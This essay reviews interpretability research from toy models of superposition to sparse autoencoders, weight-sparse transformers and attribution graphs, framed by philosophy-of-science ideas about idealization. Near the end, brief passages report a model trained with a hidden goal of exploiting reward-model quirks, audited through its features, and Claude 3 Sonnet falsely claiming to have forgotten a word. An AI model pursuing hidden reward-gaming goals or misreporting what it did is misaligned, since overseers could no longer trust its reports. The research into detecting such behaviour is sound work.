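The evidence for that suspicion was indirect. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Packing more features into a layer than it has neurons would produce polysemantic neurons, but there are other possible causes, and nobody had clearly demonstrated such packing in a neural network. To find out whether it could happen at all, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). They wrote the equation for these networks from scratch, so the toy model, unlike an attention-only transformer, has no known missing part to put back.

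### Storing features and reading them back

The toy model starts from an imaginary network so large that each neuron represents exactly one feature. Its activations form a vector *x* with *n* entries. A smaller network has to store *x* in a vector *h* with only *m* entries and then reconstruct *x* from *h*.

Nobody has a list of the true features of natural data, so Elhage and colleagues generated *x* at random. Each entry is zero with probability *S*, which they call the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. They focused on high sparsity because many features of natural data seem to be rare. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. They also gave each feature an importance *I*ᵢ, since some features help a network's predictions more than others.

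The network is

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of that same direction with *h*, adds a constant *b*ᵢ, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and *b* to minimize the squared error, weighted by importance:

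L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)².

Suppose two features share a single dimension and the network stores them in opposite directions, so that W = [1, −1] and *b* is zero. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, *h* is 0.8. The dot products are 0.8 and −0.8, ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, and both readings are right. If the second feature is also present, with the value 0.3, *h* is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, each wrong by 0.3. This error, which one active feature causes in the reading of another, is called interference. The two features can share the dimension with little average error as long as they rarely occur together.

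The same trade-off appears in the loss. When exactly one feature is active, with the value 1, the loss summed over all the features it could be is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference. Without ReLU, an overlap between two directions would add the same loss whether it was positive or negative. The network would then do best by giving the *m* most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. ReLU removes the loss from negative overlaps when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive ones.

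### From dropped features to polygons

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the data.

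The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. To isolate it, the researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. They compared the results with the exact losses for storing only the first feature, storing only the second, or storing both in opposite directions. The best arrangement switches at the values where the loss of one option crosses that of another.

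Larger networks showed more structure. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions fell into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator measures how many features lie along direction *i*, including feature *i* itself. In a pair of opposites each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. In a triangle, the directions are 120 degrees apart and the squared overlap is 1/4, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds. The measured values clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon.

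Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance arises because, if a fixed number of equally important features have directions of length 1 and all the biases are zero, only the interference term in the loss can vary, and it acts like a repulsion between points on a sphere.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced central results, and their comments appeared with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the boundaries between arrangements look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed, in which both features point the same way. It occurs when both features are important and neither is rare. The equation's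 behaviour is therefore well established, but some of it depends on the choice of ReLU.

### What the model assumes

The toy model differs from a layer of a language model in at least five ways:

- The researchers know the features, because they generated them. Nobody has such a list for a language model.
- In the basic version, each feature is active or inactive independently of the others. Real features come in bundles, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals.
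- Each feature has one fixed direction, which the network uses both to store it and to read it.
- The network's only task is to reproduce its input. A language model has to use its features to predict the next token.
- There is no depth. The network stores features once and reads them once, with no further layers to combine them or to correct errors.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues later pointed out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) that the 2022 toy model also assumes unlimited fresh training data. Its networks therefore could not memorize particular examples, whereas a network trained on limited data can.

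Elhage and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in the original paper. They made features occur together, put an activation function in the middle of the network, and trained one version to compute absolute values instead of copying its input. The assumption of known features is harder to relax because the concept of a feature is abstract. They considered three definitions and preferred the one that counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and it does not provide a way to list the features of an existing model.

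"Toy Models of Superposition" says it is "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks. It describes superposition itself as likely to carry over, along with the mixture of polysemantic and single-feature neurons. It expresses much more doubt about the polygons, which it describes as seeming "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

The main evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* for the model's relevance to real networks is that its behaviour agrees with earlier observations. For example, the toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and a higher proportion of their neurons are polysemantic. This is a comparison with data, as in Luo and Chua's measurement de-idealization, but a weak one, since it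 tests only the direction of an effect and the researchers already knew the observation when they built the model. *Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment of the superposition hypothesis, rates it as validated in toy models and at best "causally suggestive" in real ones, partly because researchers have not measured the geometry of features in transformers with comparable precision.

The first experiment fits none of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization well. Elhage and colleagues wrote that if networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, one could comfortably dismiss the superposition hypothesis. The experiment therefore only had to show that such representation was possible, much as the Hawk-Dove game does for restraint in animal combat. Using the model to make the stronger claim that sparsity and importance are what govern superposition in language models would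 be minimalist idealization. Some of the paper's open questions, such as how to estimate the sparsity of features in real models, seem Galilean.

Other researchers use the toy model in a way that depends on its false assumptions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it as one of several test cases for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Because the toy model's features are known in advance, the result can be compared with the right answer, which is one mechanism for each column of W. A more realistic version without known features would be useless for this purpose, so researchers who use the model this way have no reason to de-idealize it.

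### Removing independence by hand

The two-feature case is small enough that a short calculation can remove the assumption of independence. The arithmetic below is illustrative and does not come from the paper.

Suppose two equally important features share one dimension. Each is active with probability *p*, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both are active at once with probability *q*, in which case their values are independent.

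If the network stores the features in opposite directions with zero bias, it makes errors only when both are active. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.3. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6. Two readings are wrong, so the expected loss is q × 2 × 1/6 = q/3.

The network could instead store one feature perfectly and always output the mean, *p*/2, for the other. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

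It could also store both features in the same direction, so that each reading is half their sum. If only one is active, both readings are wrong by half its value, and the average loss is 1/6. If both are active, each reading is wrong by half the difference between them, and the average loss is 1/12. The expected loss is 2(p − q)/6 + q/12 = p/3 − q/4.

With *p* = 0.1, the losses are:

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Independent (q = 0.01) | Always together (q = 0.1) |
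|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | q/3 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| Store one, guess the other | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Same direction | p/3 − q/4 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

If the two features are independent, storing them in opposite directions gives about a ninth of the loss that dropping one does. If they always occur together, storing them in opposite directions gives slightly more loss than dropping one, and storing them in the same direction gives much less loss than either.

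The formulas also show that opposite directions remain the best of the three arrangements only as long as *q*/3 is less than *p*/3 − *q*/4, or *q*/*p* is below 4/7. When one feature is active, the other must therefore be active less than about 57 per cent of the time. Under independence the figure is only 10 per cent, so the conclusion holds even with a good deal of dependence. In Sklar's terms, independence is a controllable idealization here, because one can calculate how much a violation changes the loss and when it changes the best arrangement.

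When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features occur together, the trained networks stored them at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less room, and in a single merged direction if there was even less. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon as long as each pair was active no more than about 5 per cent of the time. The pairs merged one after another as the features became more common.

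The calculation can be this complete only because *p* and *q* are given and there are just two features. Elhage and colleagues considered correlations essential for understanding superposition in the real world but said they were far from having a comprehensive theory of them. Nobody can yet list a language model's features, let alone say how often each pair occurs together.

### How many features a layer can hold

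Theorists have since studied how many features a layer could hold in principle, whatever those features are. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separated two claims that earlier work, including the 2022 paper, often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each value can be recovered with a single dot product, to within some error ε.

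Suppose a layer has to represent *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active at once. If the features must be represented linearly but can be decoded by any method, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the features must be decoded with dot products, Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Adding a bias and an activation function to the dot product, as the toy model does, does not significantly change these bounds.

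The k² term comes from interference. A dot product for one feature also includes an error from every other active feature, and in the worst case all these errors have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so *d* must grow in proportion to k².

Under both decoding rules, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as *k* stays fixed. In the toy model, however, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so doubling the number of features also doubles the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues noted that, at a given sparsity, the number of features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

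The bounds of Garg and colleagues cover every possible combination of *k* features, including combinations that no text would ever contain. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked for less, namely that the readings for any one given combination be accurate with high probability. If the directions are random, the errors have mixed signs and partly cancel. Without noise, it is then enough that

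d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This grows with *k* instead of k². To get a sense of the difference, take a million features, 20 of them active, an error of up to 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent. The formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. A similar rough estimate for random directions that must handle every combination gives about 100,000.

The lower figure depends on the assumption that the directions are random and independent of which features are active. The toy model is a reason to doubt this assumption, because its directions changed when features occurred together. Vompa acknowledges that features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps the network when both are present. But the network may have to recover features without that help when it reads an unfamiliar combination, such as Christmas in July.

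The work of Garg and colleagues is also relevant to the polygons, because the toy model uses the same matrix to store and read features. If a network can use different directions for storing and reading, each feature's reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions, but the storage directions can be highly correlated with one another. The regular shapes found in 2022 may therefore depend heavily on using one matrix for both storing and reading, in which case there is little reason to expect them in a language model.

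### Changing the network to suit the model

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways of dealing with superposition: training networks that have none, finding an ordinary network's feature directions after training, and combining the two by training networks with less superposition so that their features are easier to decode afterward. They believed that any of these would work for their toy models but that all would be very difficult for a large language model.

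In the toy models, superposition is easy to remove by penalizing the size of the activations during training, but this raises the loss. Because superposition appeared abruptly, *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that every network might have a regime in which it is completely absent. A network in that regime would need many more neurons, since each rare feature would need its own. The paper suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each input, might reduce the extra computation.

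Many of the same researchers had already tried to reduce superposition in full transformers. A few months before the toy model appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. Strongly active neurons therefore suppress weaker ones. For example, the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The aim was to encourage features to line up with single neurons.

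In blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activated a given neuron 60 per cent of the time in SoLU networks, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary transformers. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU also made the networks perform like ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra layer normalization after it restored the performance, possibly because normalization rescales the whole vector, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can regain its size. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features survive this way, as small activations that are even harder to interpret than before. They still considered the change worthwhile and took the results as moderate evidence for superposition.

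Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a network connects to only a few others, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

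The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error low, fixing each removed component at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks (ordinary networks that use nearly all their weights) with the same training loss. When they removed only the circuit instead, performance on the task was severely worse.

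Some circuits are small enough to describe completely. The one for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the network outputs.

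Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the network to output one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction and found that long lists cause the same error in dense networks of similar capability. This is some of their best evidence that studying sparse networks can help researchers understand ordinary ones, although two networks can make the same error for different reasons.

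Later work looked at single weights instead of whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined OpenAI's coding transformer and other networks, and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, though this was not true of the dense models it tested.

Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Even in the small networks, a concept is often spread across several components that also have other functions, especially on harder tasks. The researchers expect such networks will never be efficient enough to compete with frontier models.

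In both projects, researchers changed the language model so that it came closer to the toy model's simplest case, in which each feature has its own neuron. This reverses the usual direction of de-idealization, which would add complications to the toy model until it resembled a language model. It is causal idealization in McMullin's sense, because the researchers simplified the network itself. Similarly, Galileo's account of falling bodies holds in a chamber without air, but anyone who applies it outside still needs to know how much difference the air makes.

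Gao and colleagues tried to supply that missing link for networks with what they call bridges. They took an existing four-layer dense network and trained a sparse one alongside it. Before every attention and MLP layer, a bridge translated each network's activations into the other's. They also ran hybrids that used the early layers of one network and the later layers of the other, and trained the sparse network so that the hybrids gave nearly the same output as the dense original.

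They then altered one understandable component of the sparse network and translated the change back to the dense network. In one test, a string had opened with a double quotation mark, and they set the component that records the type of mark as if it were single. The dense network became much more likely to output a single mark. In another test, they changed a component that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense network's output moved in the right direction, but less steeply.

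These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that a feature found in the sparse network can have a counterpart in the dense one, but not that the dense network computes the feature by the same steps. Training had forced the two sets of activations to correspond, and there may be more than one way to compute the same activations.

Gao and colleagues hope that bridged networks will also help researchers study interference weights. In the toy model, these are the small entries of WᵀW that link two features only because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them a central issue for explaining how a network works in general and not just why it gave one output. Gao and colleagues also propose training sparse networks up to the capability of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models, or bridging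 a frontier model only on a narrow range of behaviour such as deception. For a model already deployed, the alternative is to leave the network as it is and search its activations for feature directions.

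## From the toy model to dictionaries of features in production models

To search an existing network for feature directions, researchers use dictionary learning, a family of methods that rewrite data as sums of a few elements from a long list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues for applying it to superposition. Superposition is useful only when few features are active at once, so each activation vector of a language model that uses it should be a sum of a few directions, and dictionary learning may find the features. Researchers who rely on this argument apply the toy model's description of a layer to networks whose features nobody knows.

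### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for each of *F* features, where *F* is usually much larger than the number of entries in *x*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ).

It then tries to rebuild *x* from those strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

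Here *e*ᵢ is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes to the activations, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are constants. The list of directions *d*ᵢ is the dictionary. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

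The toy network from 2022 stored two features in opposite directions along one dimension. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the directions 1 and −1 decodes an activation of 0.8 as the first feature with strength 0.8, and an activation of −0.3 as the second with strength 0.3. If both features are active with those strengths, the activation is 0.5, which the autoencoder decodes as the first feature alone with strength 0.5. No method could recover both features from that activation alone, because the first feature with strength 0.5 would produce the same value. The autoencoder therefore works only to the extent that the two features are rarely active together.

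The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an error known as shrinkage. When one feature of true strength *a* accounts for an activation and its direction has length 1, the loss for an estimated strength f is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2.

Like the toy model, an autoencoder of this kind assumes that activations are sums of features, that each feature is a single direction, and that few features are active at once. But it can use different directions to detect a feature and to store it. Neel Nanda, who replicated the first large experiment with such an autoencoder, found that the two directions for a feature had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. This supports the doubt that Garg and colleagues' work cast on the toy model's use of a single matrix.

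### A one-layer transformer with its MLP layer restored

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran that first large experiment in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The attention-only transformers of 2021 had no MLP layer, and adding one gave the researchers what they considered the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand.

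They had first tried to train networks without superposition, but gave up because neurons can respond to unrelated features even without it. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to split its probability between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours this arrangement. This happens because of the cross-entropy loss used for predicting tokens, and need not happen with squared error, which the 2022 toy model used. The toy model's simpler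 task had therefore hidden a cause of polysemantic neurons.

Bricken and colleagues then left the transformer unchanged, collected 8 billion activation vectors from its MLP layer, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They considered stronger dictionary learning methods but worried that these might recover features the transformer itself cannot access. They used sparse autoencoders because these resemble an MLP layer and so should have a similar ability to extract features.

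One of the few features tested in detail responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone looking only at neurons would have missed it. A second transformer with different random starting weights had a feature that correlated with the Arabic feature at 0.91.

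The features' effects on output are especially informative because the autoencoder is not trained on them. Patterns in the text alone could produce tidy features, but could not make the transformer use them sensibly. As a further control, the researchers trained a dictionary on the transformer with its weights shuffled. It contained many single-token features, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

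To check whether the typical feature was as clear as these examples, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. When the researchers replaced the MLP activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 features, the transformer kept 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent.

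These percentages do not measure how many of the transformer's features the researchers had found. In a toy model, they could compare the dictionary with the features they had put in, and Bricken and colleagues call such checks crucial to their early progress. They had no list of features for even a one-layer transformer and could not confirm that a dictionary was correct. They looked for a single number that would identify a good dictionary but found nothing satisfactory, so they combined reconstruction error, counts of how often features were active, and their own judgement of whether the features made sense.

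The results also changed how Bricken and colleagues saw the 2022 toy model. It had led them to expect directions that repel one another and spread out roughly evenly, but in the transformer, related features clump together. They suspect this is mainly because these features have similar effects on the output, and the toy model had nothing comparable. They also raised the possibility that some features need more than one dimension. They nevertheless became more confident that some version of superposition is real.

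### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, the same group published results from a production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The researchers used the vectors that pass between layers about halfway through the network, partly because these vectors have fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

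| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features (approximate) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active. Many features were far more abstract than any in the one-layer transformer. One responds to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues forced this feature to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output that the code would have produced without the error.

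Such interventions are good evidence that Sonnet uses the feature, because the researchers had interpreted it from the texts that activate it and then predicted what changing it would do. Other tests were weaker for the large transformer than for the small one. Arabic script can be identified from a list of characters, but there is no similar list for identifying texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers therefore asked another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well about 1,000 texts matched each of several features. Texts that strongly activated a feature matched it well, and texts that weakly activated it matched less well. The researchers had more trouble testing whether a feature is reliably active when its concept is present, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature as an alarm, and they did not find a rigorous way to measure this at scale.

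A feature's effect on the output also became harder to calculate. In a one-layer transformer, a feature's influence on the next token is approximately linear, and researchers can calculate it from the weights. In Sonnet, the influence passes through many more layers, so researchers have to intervene on the feature and observe how the output changes.

### What larger dictionaries do not fix

The reconstructions from the three dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law in computation, so reducing the loss by a given proportion requires multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor each time.

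Part of the shortfall comes from missing features. Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs. A dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency reaches roughly one divided by the number of live features. To include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would therefore probably need about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

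The error might also contain more than missing features. If the toy model's assumptions held exactly, a large enough dictionary would in principle leave almost no error. But if some of what Sonnet represents is not a sparse sum of single directions, adding entries may only approximate it more closely. The percentage of variance explained cannot distinguish these cases, and it does not show whether the unexplained part matters for behaviour.

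Larger dictionaries also divide features of smaller ones into several, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and symbols, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not expected the transformer to distinguish such strings, so they learned something about it from the splitting. But one dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. These might reflect how the transformer works, since the best prediction after "the" in a physics text is not just a blend of what follows "the" and what occurs in physics. They might also result from the penalty on feature activity, which favours one specific feature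 over two general ones.

The toy model has a definite number of features because its builders chose that number, but feature splitting makes it doubtful that a language model has one. Bricken and colleagues replied that an exact number may be unnecessary if smaller dictionaries give a coarser but still accurate summary of the same features.

Absorption is a more troublesome effect, because it leaves gaps in a feature that looks general. An illustrative calculation shows how the penalty can cause it. Suppose a layer represents "Arabic script" and "the Arabic prefix *al-*" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have strength 1 whenever the prefix occurs. A dictionary with those two directions incurs a penalty of 2λ on the prefix. If the dictionary instead represents the prefix with a single direction halfway between them, at strength √2, and the general feature stays inactive there,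 the reconstruction is still perfect but the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a feature for Arabic script that misses the prefix. The Arabic feature in the one-layer transformer failed on five examples of this prefix, and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. This is consistent with absorption but does not prove that it was the cause.

All this would matter less if the features were still the best tool for practical work. But in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, which learn a single direction from labelled examples, did better than classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from training. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

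Defenders of dictionaries can reply that the two methods serve different purposes. To build a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought of. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. Among the active features they noticed one for internal conflict, which they had not predicted would be relevant. When they strengthened it, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They also built simple probe directions from the few examples they had used to find several features, and most of those directions failed to change Sonnet's behaviour as expected. That comparison favours dictionaries only when examples are few. In DeepMind's task, the target was known and labels were plentiful, so the dictionary lost its main advantage but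 still introduced errors.

### From features to the steps between them

A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of one layer's activations, not how the network computes them. Anthropic's next method addressed this by replacing the MLP layers. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using features that are mostly inactive. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature detects something at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the strengths of the features at layer *k*, the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

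ŷ⁽ℓ⁾ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W⁽ᵏ→ℓ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾.

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that favours sparse activity.

Neurons had stopped the attention-only analysis because they prevent researchers from splitting a network into separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by replacing the neurons with transcoder features and holding the attention weights and normalization factors at their values on one particular prompt. The total input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. They could draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects on one another as arrows.

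The replacement is imperfect. A transcoder with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer research model, and one with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence.

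To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add error nodes to the graph, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only by construction, and nobody can interpret an error node. In one example graph, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. The share traced to the prompt was 37 per cent when each layer had its own transcoder. The researchers then prune each graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

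*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to features that promote "Austin", as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar sentence about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not have led to Sacramento.

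Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they believe that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what Haiku does.

One case shows how such a method might help with an audit. Other researchers had trained a model with the hidden goal of giving answers that suit certain quirks of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The quirks came from fictional documents, and one of them was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but for only 1 of the same 100 prompts without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse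 from about 48 to 12 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the training, so this does not show that they could have found an unknown goal.

### Whether the graph follows the model's own steps

A transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Suppose feature A at one layer produces feature B at the next, and B produces the output at a third. A cross-layer transcoder can let A contribute directly to both later layers and omit B. This can lower the sparsity penalty because fewer features are active, even though it skips a step the network took. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case that may be similar. On an analogy about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another in turn. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the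 first layer, and the exchange with Denmark disappeared from the graph.

To measure such discrepancies, they altered the activations in both the original model and the prompt-specific replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then accumulated from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong. With larger dictionaries, the effects matched slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size. Adding features can therefore reduce reconstruction error while making the replacement respond less like the original, which counts against the hope that more features will fix everything.

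Attention is the other large omission. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers could explain attention but had to leave out the MLP layers, which they could partly explain by early 2025. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill the gap in attention with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

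Researchers outside Anthropic can now check this work on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for producing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations. So DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders did not lead all its researchers to abandon related methods.

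### Assumptions removed and assumptions carried over

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers removed most of the toy model's false assumptions about the network and its data. The production models have many layers, predict real text, and represent features that occur together. The researchers also had to give up the assumption that they know the features, and so lost the best way to check their results.

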